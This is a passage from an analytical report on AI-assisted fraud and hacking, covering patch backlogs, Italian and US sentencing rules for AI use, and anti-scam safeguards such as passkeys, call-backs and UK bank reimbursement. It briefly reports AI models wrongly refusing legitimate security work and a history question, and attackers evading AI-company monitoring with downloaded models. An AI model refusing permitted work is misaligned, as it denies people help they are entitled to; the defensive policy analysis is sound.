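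For now, outsiders often learn about such attacks because the attackers are careless. CrowdStrike could identify the agents in its four cases because all four attackers left their tools in folders that anyone on the internet could open. An attacker who protected those folders and ran a downloaded model would have avoided both CrowdStrike's discovery and the kind Anthropic made in 2025, and nobody knows how many such attackers there are.

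### Finding flaws faster than companies repair them

Defenders have one advantage over attackers, because they can remove a flaw for everyone. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. According to Horne, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, and large technology providers have been fixing hundreds in a single update.

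These counts of repairs give a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one and do not separate the flaws AI found from those people found. A comparison between models is more direct evidence of AI's contribution. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, which The Decoder reports missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the program's source code. Software makers may gain more from such models than outside attackers do, because software makers always have their own source code and outside attackers have it only for some programs.

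A repair protects a company only after the company installs it. Until then, publishing the repair can make matters worse, because it tells attackers that a flaw exists and roughly where. The number of flaws in this dangerous state depends on two things:

> published but unrepaired flaws = repairs released per day × average days before installation

Suppose suppliers release 10 relevant repairs a day and a company takes 14 days to install each one. The company then always has 140 published flaws still unrepaired in its systems. If AI triples the number of repairs and each still takes 14 days to install, it has 420. To get back to 140, it would have to install each repair in less than five days while handling three times as many. The company benefits in the long run, because every installed repair removes a flaw that an attacker might otherwise have found first. But until a repair is installed,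 attackers who were unable to find the flaw themselves can exploit it because defenders have published it.

Two weeks would already be too slow for many flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that Chinese-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public proof of concept. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to install patches within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Connecting fewer systems matters most for factories and power plants because, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), some of their control systems cannot be patched even within three days.

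Companies could let AI install the repairs too, but a mistake does more harm to them than to an attacker. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another victim, but a hospital whose agent crashes one may have to cancel operations. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Many found that leading models refused legitimate security work, and OpenAI has since given vetted defenders a less restricted model (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

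If Chismon is right, computer intrusion is moving towards a defender asymmetry, but the statistics did not yet show it in the autumn. In September and again in early November, officials had seen record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. The increase that the NCSC reported later in November was in AI-assisted attacks, some of which may have replaced attacks that the same people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

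A shortage of people to respond to attacks may be the first sign of strain. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells help in responding to break-ins, say AI-run attacks and critical flaws are increasing demand for that help and security teams will have to reorganise to cope. Overloaded teams could then detect a smaller share of intrusions, as happened at the bank with too many alerts.

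## Laws that punish AI use more heavily

A legislature can raise the penalty for an offence when AI makes it harder to resist or detect, as Italy did with Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The law added number 11-undecies to the general list of aggravating circumstances in Article 61 of the penal code. An aggravating circumstance is a fact about how someone committed an offence that raises the penalty. The new one can apply to any offence and raises the penalty by up to a third, so a three-year sentence can become four years.

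The increase applies only if a court finds that the AI was an "insidious means", that its use hindered "public or private defence", or that it worsened the consequences of the offence. According to Picotti's *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, the original draft required only that the offender use AI. Under that wording, a fraudster who used ChatGPT to correct his spelling would have faced the same increase as one who used AI to clone a voice. Under the final text, the increase should not apply if AI only saved the offender time.

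### What a court has to find

The prosecution first has to prove that the offender used an AI system. Italy uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, which covers automated systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to a commentary in the law journal Sistema penale (2025), this probably includes software that people don't normally consider intelligent, and disputes are likely over tools that offenders obtain illegally, since these will not have gone through the AI Act's procedures.

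The law doesn't define an insidious means. Picotti suggests that, at a minimum, it might be enough for the offender to hide the fact that AI was involved. Practically every scammer who uses a chatbot would meet that test. A court could instead require evidence that the AI was capable of deceiving the victim. The same law includes such a requirement in its new offence of spreading AI-generated or altered images, videos or voices, which covers only material likely to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The legislature didn't repeat this requirement in the aggravating circumstance, and both the defence and the prosecution could use that omission in their arguments.

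The wording on hindering public or private defence comes closest to describing a worse position for the defender. It follows an older aggravating circumstance, Article 61 no. 5, which applies when an offender exploits the time, the place or a person's condition, including age, in a way that hinders defence. In 2021 the United Sections of Italy's Court of Cassation held that committing an offence at night can be enough, but only if the darkness actually hindered defence in that case. If courts treat AI the same way, a prosecutor will have to show that it hindered the defences of the particular victim or bank. Experiments showing that people generally struggle to recognise cloned voices would help but would not be enough.

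Picotti adds that AI may do more to help offenders evade defences than to hinder those defences, because victims may not notice the offence at all. A strict court could treat the two differently. One criminal group has used AI-written scripts to erase forensic evidence, which clearly hinders an investigation. It is less clear that a phishing email hinders anyone merely by being well written. Overload would be even harder to fit into the rule. If thousands of AI-assisted frauds overwhelm a bank's staff, they have certainly weakened its defences, but a court would have to decide how much of the damage one defendant caused.

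A court can apply the new circumstance under the third condition, worse consequences, without finding that AI made the offence harder to resist or detect. For example, an intruder who uses AI to pick the most embarrassing files from a stolen archive does more harm but is no harder to stop or catch.

### Overlap with older rules

Picotti mainly objects that much of this duplicates existing law. Article 61 does not allow a court to raise the penalty for something that is already an element of the offence. Deception is an element of fraud, so a court cannot raise the penalty if the insidious means is simply that deception. The same problem can arise with computer fraud, illegal interception and forgery, where AI may just be how the offender carried out the alteration or deception that the law already punishes.

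The conditions also resemble older aggravating circumstances. Article 61 no. 5 already covers hindered defence, and no. 8 covers worsened consequences. Vaccari (2025) notes in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025* that courts seldom apply no. 8, however. He thinks the legislature accepted some redundancy to stress that AI is dangerous. Picotti similarly regards the new penalties as mainly symbolic.

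The overlap can even reduce a sentence. Picotti argues that if the law had kept the draft's simple wording, a court could have combined the AI increase with one under no. 5 or no. 8. Two increases of a third would raise three years to five years and four months. The new circumstance includes hindered defence and worse consequences in its definition, so it applies instead of the older rules in these cases, and the single increase gives a maximum of four years.

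The objection is weaker for hindered defence than for deception. Article 61 no. 5 applies when an offender exploits circumstances such as darkness or a victim's old age. A voice clone creates the disadvantage itself, even for a healthy adult in daylight. The new rule can therefore cover cases that the old one may not, if the prosecution can prove that the clone hindered the defence.

Picotti expects that proof to be difficult, and Vaccari leaves the interpretation to future court practice. Rulings are likely to take time, because the heavier penalty cannot apply to acts committed before the law took effect. It therefore cannot apply to the fraud in which callers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, which the press had already reported in February 2025. Sistema penale gives that fraud as a clear example of AI serving as an offender's tool.

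### The Fideuram call and the Braunschweig emails

The Fideuram fraud took place in February 2026, four months after the law took effect, so the new circumstance could apply if the police find the callers. Prosecutors would first need evidence of AI use, such as cloning software on a suspect's computer, that is stronger than the word of two unnamed sources.

If the prosecution could prove the cloning, its best argument would be that the AI hindered private defence. The chairman knew the lawyer's voice and would probably have noticed an ordinary impostor, since people accept clones far more readily than human sound-alikes. This argument also avoids most of the overlap with fraud, because it concerns how much harder the clone made the deception to detect, not just the deception itself.

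The defence could answer that the chairman might have paid even without the clone. The argument that AI made the consequences worse would be weaker, because no published evidence links AI to the laundering of the money still missing.

Personalised phishing is a harder case. Suppose an offender in Italy used the Braunschweig system to steal passwords. Among people with public information, 10.4% clicked on the AI's personal emails and 5.9% on generic ones. If everyone who would fall for a generic email would also fall for a personal one, about 57% of the AI's victims would have clicked on a generic email anyway. For any one victim, the AI more likely than not made no difference.

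A prosecutor could reply that a more persuasive email hinders defence even if a particular victim would have clicked on a cruder one. But the defendant could point out that the human expert's emails worked more than twice as often as the AI's, so the AI's were easier to resist. The law doesn't specify whether the court should compare the AI's email with a generic one, one written by a person or no email at all, and the result depends on that choice.

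None of the three conditions clearly covers the system's greatest advantage, the writing time it saved. A court might count the larger number of victims as a worse consequence, but the offender may already face punishment for a separate offence against each victim.

### Market manipulation, where using AI is enough

Law 132/2025 raises the penalty for three offences whenever the offender used AI, whatever effect the AI had. The first is deceiving people to interfere with their political rights, which carries two to six years if the offender used AI, instead of one to five. The second is manipulating the price of unlisted securities or trust in a bank's finances, and the third is manipulating the price of listed securities.

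The special rule has the opposite problem from the general rule, in that proof is easy but it covers too much. Picotti points out that AI is a normal and legal part of trading, so nearly every case of price manipulation could qualify automatically. If someone in Italy published an invented takeover bid like Woolcott's, using a letter template from ChatGPT might trigger the special rule, even if AI did not help hide anything from investigators. That person would then face the same range of penalties as a spoofer whose software had learned to imitate an honest market maker.

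Italian law applies aggravating circumstances even to offenders who overlooked them through negligence. According to Picotti, a trader could therefore face the heavier penalty without intending the AI to be the instrument of the manipulation.

But the prosecution still has to prove the manipulation itself. Sistema penale notes that a trading algorithm may choose a strategy that its operator did not foresee or want. If no person is guilty as a result, as might happen when algorithms learn to hold back from competing, there is no offence and the heavier penalty cannot apply.

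Sources also disagree about whether the penalty for manipulating listed securities went up. The new range for AI-assisted manipulation is two to seven years. Vaccari gives the ordinary range as one to six years, so the new range would be an increase. Picotti gives the ordinary range as two to twelve years, because a 2005 law had raised it, and Sistema penale uses the same range.

| Reading | Prison term without AI | Prison term with AI |
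|---|---|---|
| Vaccari | 1 to 6 years | 2 to 7 years |
| New range applied literally to the 2005 penalty | 2 to 12 years | 2 to 7 years |
| Picotti | 2 to 7 years, reduced from 2 to 12 | 2 to 7 years |

The range of two to twelve is exactly double that of one to six, which fits the explanation that Vaccari quotes the article's own wording, while the increase is in a separate law. Picotti and Sistema penale therefore probably have the better reading. Sistema penale calls the new range an oversight by the legislature.

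Taken literally, a law meant to punish AI-assisted manipulation more heavily would give a defendant a reason to prove that he had used AI, since this would cut his maximum sentence by five years. Picotti avoids this absurd result by arguing that the ordinary penalty must fall too, because it can't exceed the aggravated one. He relies on a 2023 Court of Cassation ruling that a later, milder rule had repealed an earlier, incompatible increase. On this view, the law has reduced the maximum sentence for all manipulation of listed securities.

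The government has since used its powers under Law 132/2025 to prepare further rules. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, describes a decree that the cabinet approved on 4 August 2026. It creates an offence for people who endanger lives, public safety or the state by failing to take safety measures in high-risk AI systems. It also makes companies liable for that offence and for illegally spreading AI fakes. Rinaldini mentions no change to the penalties for market manipulation.

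### The American debate over sophisticated means

In the United States, Congress sets the maximum penalty for each federal offence, and advisory guidelines help judges choose a sentence. The guidelines add up points called offence levels. For a first offender at level 14, two more levels raise the recommended prison term from 15–21 to 21–27 months.

Fraud and tax offenders already receive two extra levels if they used "sophisticated means", and a similar rule applies to money laundering. The current definition covers especially complex or intricate ways of committing or concealing an offence. Its examples include shell companies and offshore accounts, and it does not mention AI. An approach like this could cover elaborate laundering like that which followed the Fideuram fraud. Italy's AI rule would miss such laundering unless someone showed that AI had played a part.

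The US Justice Department has asked for a sentencing enhancement specifically for AI use. Its request distinguishes AI use that makes crimes easier, makes them more harmful or helps offenders avoid detection. These categories correspond fairly closely to attacker effort, the size of the loss and the defender's position. If any one of them were enough to trigger the enhancement, offenders could face longer sentences just for saving time, which Italy's general rule avoids.

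In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, proposed a new definition of sophisticated means. Its *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) defined the term as committing or concealing an offence in a more complex way than is typical for that offence, and using "advanced or emerging technologies" was one way to reach that complexity. One version of the proposal would have created a general rule for all kinds of federal offence, in line with another Justice Department request. The other would have changed only the five guidelines that already had such a rule.

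The proposal stated that offenders often use sophisticated means to increase the scale of an offence or make it especially difficult to detect, but it did not make this a condition. A court could therefore have added two levels for an elaborate AI scheme that a bank spotted immediately.

The opposite problem would have been more common. A voice clone can be very hard to recognise even though making one is not very complex. The standard would also have shifted over time. Once most fraudsters use voice clones, a fraud that uses one is no more complex than the typical fraud, although the voice may be just as hard to recognise as before.

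Commenters on the existing rule had complained that courts apply it to commonplace technology. The Commission responded with optional wording that would have limited the new definition to technology used in ways that are not routine for ordinary users. It also asked whether it should explain which technologies count as emerging and how complex a typical offence is. Without such guidance, two judges could easily treat the same chatbot differently.

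The Commission adopted neither version, so the old definition of sophisticated means remains, with no reference to emerging technologies. The Commission voted on a smaller package on 16 April 2026, and Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* lists the change to sophisticated means among the proposals left out. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, describes the seven amendments that passed, none of which concerns sophisticated means. The Commission sent the package to Congress on 30 April, and the changes are due to take effect on 1 November (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Federal Register Notice*, 2026).

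Under the existing fraud guideline, showing that the use of AI was sophisticated may not raise the offence level any further. The same two levels apply if a substantial part of the scheme took place outside the United States, and a court can't add them twice under that rule. If a court convicted the three foreign men charged over the $129 million fraud and found that they had run much of it from abroad, it could apply the increase without deciding whether their voice imitation was sophisticated. The proposed general rule would have been separate, so it could have added two more levels for the use of AI.

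The AI Fraud Deterrence Act (H.R. 6306), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in November 2025, would raise maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering when the offender used AI. Like Italy's rule on market manipulation, it doesn't require proof that the AI made the offence harder to resist or detect. This would spare prosecutors difficult comparisons like those in the Fideuram and phishing examples. But a trafficked worker in a scam compound who used ChatGPT to translate messages could also face a higher maximum penalty, unless they had a defence such as duress.

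### How much a longer sentence deters

Heavier penalties can serve purposes other than deterrence. A legislature may think that someone who leaves victims less able to protect themselves deserves more punishment, and an offender in prison can't easily commit more frauds. Deterrence, however, depends on offenders expecting to be caught. In the simplest model, they consider the sentence multiplied by the chance of receiving it:

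> expected penalty = chance of conviction × sentence

Suppose an offender without AI has a 10% chance of conviction and faces three years, which gives an expected penalty of 0.3 years. If AI lowers the chance to 7.5% and the sentence rises to four years, the expected penalty is still 0.3 years. If AI halves the chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 years even with the longer sentence. Italy's maximum increase of a third can therefore offset a drop of at most a quarter in the chance of conviction.

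By one estimate, police catch fewer than 0.05% of offenders in Southeast Asia's scam companies. At that rate, an extra year in prison for using AI adds less than four and a half hours to the expected penalty, so an offender who could save weeks of writing with AI has little reason to give it up.

Research on deterrence suggests that even this model may give too much weight to sentence length. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the likelihood of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He attributed most of the effect to the chance of being caught. The studies mainly concern conventional crime and do not directly measure how online fraudsters respond, but fraudsters who work from abroad under false names have even less reason to worry about an extra year in prison.

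A penalty that depends on a narrow set of facts may also go unused for years. In April 2026, the US Sentencing Commission voted to delete 26 sentencing rules that courts had not applied in five years. Its proposed list included a rule that added ten levels for using a computer to publish certain people's protected personal information. Some of these rules covered rare offences, so disuse does not show that they were badly written.

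Longer sentences are more likely to deter people whom the authorities can readily identify, such as market manipulators, whose orders are usually easy to trace. But if Picotti is right, Italy's new law has lowered their maximum sentence from twelve years to seven.

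## Safeguards that still work when the deception is convincing

Longer prison sentences do little to deter fraudsters who expect never to face a court, so protection depends mostly on stopping the attempt or the payment. Some safeguards work only if someone recognises a message, voice or picture as fake, and AI weakens them by making fakes more convincing. Others work equally well however convincing the fake is. For example, an employee who gets a call from a clone of the chief executive's voice can call back on a known number and reach the real chief executive.

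### Training employees to recognise phishing

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study of this method with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian health system. The health system randomly assigned the employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked.

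In California, trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. An attacker can raise the rate by much more than that by choosing a better topic. In the same study, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. In Braunschweig, the AI's personalised emails raised the click rate among comparable people by 4.5 points, which is also more than training lowered it in California.

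A single click can be enough for a break-in. If each employee has an independent 10% chance of clicking, an attacker who writes to 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one click. Lowering each employee's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces the attacker's chance only to 82%. In the Californian study, 56% of employees clicked at least once in the eight months.

More than half of the visits to the training page ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later. The exercise may have taught them something, or more careful people may have been more likely to finish it. How recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course made no difference.

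An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021), found signs that training can do harm. Half the participants saw a training page after clicking, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), warns that such training can make employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, the follow-up did find a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well.

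The Californian study measured only clicks, so training might still lead employees to report more phishing emails. But training takes a lot of working time and does very little to restore employees' resistance to well-written messages.

### Scam warnings

Software can also warn people while they are reading a message. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FraudShield*, showed 200 people fraudulent text and asked whether it was a scam. For half of them, the software highlighted suspicious wording, such as urgent demands or requests for passwords. In that group, 97% recognised the scam, compared with 76% of those who saw plain text.

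Everyone in the survey saw a scam, so it could not measure how often the software highlights honest text by mistake, but the software can do so. In one test, a language model refused to answer a history question about a 1786 petition by Leeds wool workers because the software had marked the petition's urgent tone as a possible sign of fraud. The model answered once the software filtered out its lower-confidence findings.

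Xu and colleagues designed the software mainly to protect language models from fraud. With its help, models rejected only 59% to 76% of fake job adverts, which look much like real ones. The software may be similarly limited in protecting people when AI helps a scammer write messages with nothing unusual to highlight.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a file came from. For example, a camera can add a cryptographic signature to a photograph, or an AI image generator can hide a watermark in its output. Offenders can avoid a watermark by using a generator that doesn't add one, and a screenshot usually removes a signature stored alongside the picture. An ordinary telephone call has no place for such a signature.

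A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake when most genuine pictures also lack one. If 10% of genuine pictures carry a valid signature and no fakes do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only about 1.1. If 99% of genuine pictures carried one, the factor would be 100.

Signatures are therefore most useful where the person checking can insist on them. A bank that accepts only passports with a valid chip does not have to judge whether the portrait looks real, but it also turns away honest applicants whose documents have no chip.

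### Calling back on a known number

In a separate-channel check, the recipient confirms a request through a channel the requester did not supply. It protects against stolen email accounts as well as cloned voices.

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* describes 391 cases in which scammers took over a WhatsApp account and asked its owner's contacts for money. The victims typically discovered the fraud only when they checked with the real owner. Calling the owner before paying would probably have exposed many of these scams, but the cases can't show how often that check succeeds, because people who called first lost nothing and don't appear among the victims.

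Companies in Singapore lost S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026 to impostors posing as suppliers, clients or managers, mostly by email, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The average loss across the 262 cases was about S$219,000. If a verification call takes S$10 worth of staff time, preventing one average loss would cover the cost of almost 22,000 calls.

The check fails if the employee uses a number from the fraudulent message or replies in the same hijacked chat. It also fails if employees call back only when they are suspicious, because then someone still has to recognise the fake. A company can avoid this by requiring a call for every change of account details and every payment above a certain size, even if the chief executive says it is urgent. The check is much less useful in a romance scam, because the scammer has usually invented the person and there is nobody real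 to call.

Banks can make the check easier for their customers. Major banks in Singapore now send a notice through their app whenever they call a customer. A customer who sees no notice while talking to a supposed bank employee has good reason to hang up, though a frightened person may not think to look. Singapore's police also plan to test a single number prefix for their calls. This protects people less well unless telephone companies block false numbers, since scammers could imitate the prefix and seem more trustworthy.

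### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

A passkey replaces a password with a secret key on the user's device. At login, the website sends a random number and the device signs it, but only for the web address where the user created the passkey. A phishing page has a different address, so it receives nothing that an offender could use to log in to the real site, even if the user completely believes the phishing email.

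Codes sent by text message offer less protection, because an offender can immediately use a code that a victim types into a fake page. Google reported in 2019 that such codes had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. During the study, no user who relied only on a physical security key, which works on the same principle as a passkey, fell victim to targeted phishing. This evidence is much stronger than any evidence that training works. HR Dive reports that Ho and colleagues also recommend technical measures, including password managers that work only on the correct web address.

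This protection inconveniences honest users mainly when they lose a device and have to regain access. An offender can also exploit the recovery procedure by persuading support staff that he owns the account, perhaps with a cloned voice. And if a website still accepts passwords, an offender can use a phishing page to steal one.

Singapore introduced passkeys for Singpass, its national digital identity, on 1 July 2026. Phishing losses in Singapore had already fallen from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, so passkeys cannot explain the drop. Passkeys would not help in most scams, because they don't check whether the owner has a good reason to pay, and victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore.

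### Making banks pay for scams

In October 2024 the United Kingdom began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse consumers tricked by fraudsters into sending money to another British account. Reimbursement is limited to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The rule lets firms decide how to prevent scams. Many have improved their monitoring, and some hold risky payments while specialist staff talk to the customer.

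Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers the first year. The value of APP scams fell by about 21% from 2023, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by 12%, from 39,600 to 34,700 a month. A 21% reduction would offset a 27% increase in what fraudsters would otherwise have taken, such as one caused by AI making them more persuasive.

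The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics instead compared firms that had more to lose under the rule with firms that had less. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%. This difference would be expected if the rule worked, although unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Interviews give more reason to think the rule worked. One firm called it "the main driver behind the investment" in a programme that included payment holds and monitoring of incoming money.

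Some of the fraud may have moved to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scam payments to those accounts rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the policy, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in foreign losses, however, the reduction in fraud would be only £34 million, less than the extra spending. But fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, and the estimate doesn't include that.

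The evaluation is also weakest for long-running deceptions. Victims may take 18 months to report an investment scam, so many scams from the rule's first year were still missing from the data. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are common in romance scams, fall outside the rule. The rule would not have covered the Fideuram transfers either, because a company sent them abroad and they far exceeded the limit.

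Honest customers face more questions and delays, mainly when they make payments that look risky. Frontier Economics found little evidence of wider harm, but its summary doesn't include a false alarm rate. There is also little sign that the prospect of a refund makes people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule.

Victims now get back 65% of the money lost to these scams, up from 54%. Excluding claims that firms consider ineligible, the figure is 88%, or £316 million over 18 months (PSR, 2026). Reimbursement compensates the victim, but the fraudster often keeps the money. The firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The PSR has scheduled a consultation on the policy for December 2026.

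### Checking the account that receives the money

A convincing voice clone does not make the fraudster's bank account look more normal. The receiving bank can still see whether the account is new, whether strangers are suddenly paying into it and whether the money leaves at once. The British rule gives the bank more reason to look, because it now has to pay half of the refund.

In a Singaporean trial, the police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, with the account numbers and holders' names. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. The police brief doesn't include the number of customers the banks wrongly suspected.

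Banks can also tell the payer whether the name on the account matches the intended recipient. Britain's largest banks have done this since 2020. The payer still has to act on a mismatch, and a fraudster may have an explanation ready, such as that the payment is going through a lawyer's account. The name shown also has to be reliable. Singapore abolished nicknames on its payment service PayNow in June 2026 because scammers had used them to pose as other people and organisations.

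A fraudster can also move money to a second account before the bank closes the first. British firms reported fewer measures against these onward transfers, and attempts to make firms share data have stalled. Scammers can avoid bank accounts altogether. In Singapore, people posing as officials have told victims to hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person.

### Extending responsibility to online platforms

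Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, aims to make telephone companies and digital platforms responsible as well as banks. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties. This gives platforms that earn money from scam adverts a financial reason to remove them, which they don't have under the British rule. But victims may have to establish which company was at fault, whereas in Britain they can claim from their bank. The case for the Australian approach so far rests on incentives, and testing it would require figures like those from Britain.

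Singapore has had codes of practice for large online services since 2024. In the first half of 2026, scams involving these services fell by 14.1%, while scams overall fell by 14.4%. Because the services covered by the codes did no better than the rest, it is hard to credit the codes with the improvement.

### Blocking payments that the victim wants to make

A payment delay gives the bank time to talk to the customer, but someone in a romance scam may insist on paying. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police intervene when people "refuse to believe that they are being deceived", as SingaporeLegalAdvice puts it. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a restriction order suspends a person's bank accounts, cash machine access and credit, but allows withdrawals for living expenses. The order lasts 30 days, and the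 police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months.

The police rarely use this power. They had issued 12 orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one after deciding that the person was no longer at risk. Two others expired at the maximum length, which does not mean that the victims had stopped believing the scammer. The remaining nine were still in force.

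An order can stop a payment even when the victim is fully convinced by the deception, but someone else still has to recognise the scam. The order also takes away much of the victim's control over their own money. Ten of the 12 people under orders had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved all of these requests. Limits on the size of payments might be less intrusive, but the banks said such limits would require major changes to their systems, and the ministry decided not to prioritise them.

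Twelve orders are too few to explain the 17.9% fall in Singapore's scam losses in the first half of 2026. The ministry doesn't say how much money the orders saved.

### Monitoring by AI companies

An AI company can look for misuse in its customers' accounts, as Anthropic did when it discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. This can work even when the victims notice nothing, provided the company recognises the misuse. Governments could require such monitoring and make companies warn victims and one another. Without shared warnings, an offender whose account one company closes can open one with another company.

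Honest users lose some privacy, and security researchers risk losing their accounts because their work resembles an attack. Attackers are probably such a small share of users that most alerts would be false, as they are at banks. The company would need to investigate before closing accounts, and attackers could continue in the meantime.

Monitoring misses offenders who run downloaded models privately, as the Braunschweig researchers did. It may still catch those who prefer a commercial service because it is better or easier to use.

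Voice-cloning services can check for consent by asking the speaker to read out a random sentence and comparing the voice with the recordings that the customer wants to clone. They can also verify the customer's identity, which would help police trace misuse. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical means of ensuring the speaker's consent.

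An offender can avoid both checks by using downloadable cloning software, and might pass the reading test with a clone made elsewhere. A strict reading test would also exclude people who have lost their voice to illness and want to recreate it from old recordings. Identity checks could deter careless or impulsive offenders, but are unlikely to stop an organised gang.

### How long early access helps defenders

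AI companies can also give defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. How long this advantage lasts depends on when attackers get a comparable model:

> defenders' head start = months of early access + months until a downloadable model catches up

This assumes that the safeguards on the commercial model hold after its public release. If they fail immediately, only the months of early access remain.

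Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. An earlier assessment, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of about four months on individual hacking tasks and just under seven on a full attack against a simulated network. In most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

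Two months of early access plus the lag Epoch AI reports would give defenders eight to nine months. If the lag stays the same, a downloadable model could match the Astra models' success on AISI's hardest test network by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps do not show whether downloadable models will reproduce the large jumps in ability that commercial models made in spring 2026.

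A six-month head start gives a company that installs security fixes within 14 days enough time for 13 rounds of them. It helps much less with factory equipment that is hard to update. For some attacks, the head start has already disappeared. Epoch AI reported in October that the downloadable model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

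Once a downloadable model is as capable as a monitored one, attackers have little reason to prefer the monitored one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking tasks in a safety organisation's test. It was also cheaper than comparable commercial models. AISI estimates that a long attack on a test network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

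Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western security agencies that it is no longer possible to reserve such capabilities for well-meaning users. This is a convincing objection to permanent restrictions, but a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to make lasting repairs.

The head start is shorter for offences that require no special hacking skill. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026. Downloadable tools are already good enough for phishing and voice cloning, so delaying access to a new model would do little to prevent these offences. Protection has to come from safeguards such as call-backs, passkeys and payment checks.

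### Which safeguards fit which offence

In the table, "measured" means a study has measured the safeguard's effect on that offence. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from individual cases, related offences or tests without honest examples. "Argument" means the support is reasoning about how the safeguard works. A dash means the safeguard has little or no role. The British results count as indirect because they cover payment scams in general, without separating out those that used AI.

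| Safeguard | Must someone recognise the fake? | Personalised phishing | Romance scams | Cloned voices | Remote identity checks | Market manipulation | Computer intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness training | Yes | Measured, very small effect | Argument | Argument | – | – | Argument |
| Scam warnings | Yes | Indirect | Indirect | Argument | – | Argument | – |
| Provenance marks | Yes, unless the checker insists on a mark | – | Argument | – | Argument, for passport chips | Argument, for false news | – |
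| Separate-channel checks | No, if routine | Argument | – | Indirect | Argument | Argument, for false news | – |
| Passkeys and security keys | No | Measured, large effect | – | – | – | – | Argument, for stolen passwords |
| Payment delays, limits and reimbursement | Not by the victim | – | Indirect | Indirect | – | Argument, for trading pauses | – |
| Checks on the receiving account | Not by the victim | Argument | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | – | – |
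| Monitoring by AI companies | Only by the company | Argument | Argument | Argument | Indirect | Argument | Indirect |
| Identity checks for voice cloning | No | – | – | Argument | – | – | – |
| Early access for defenders | No | – | – | – | – | – | Argument |

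## How studies of AI misuse could measure the defender's side

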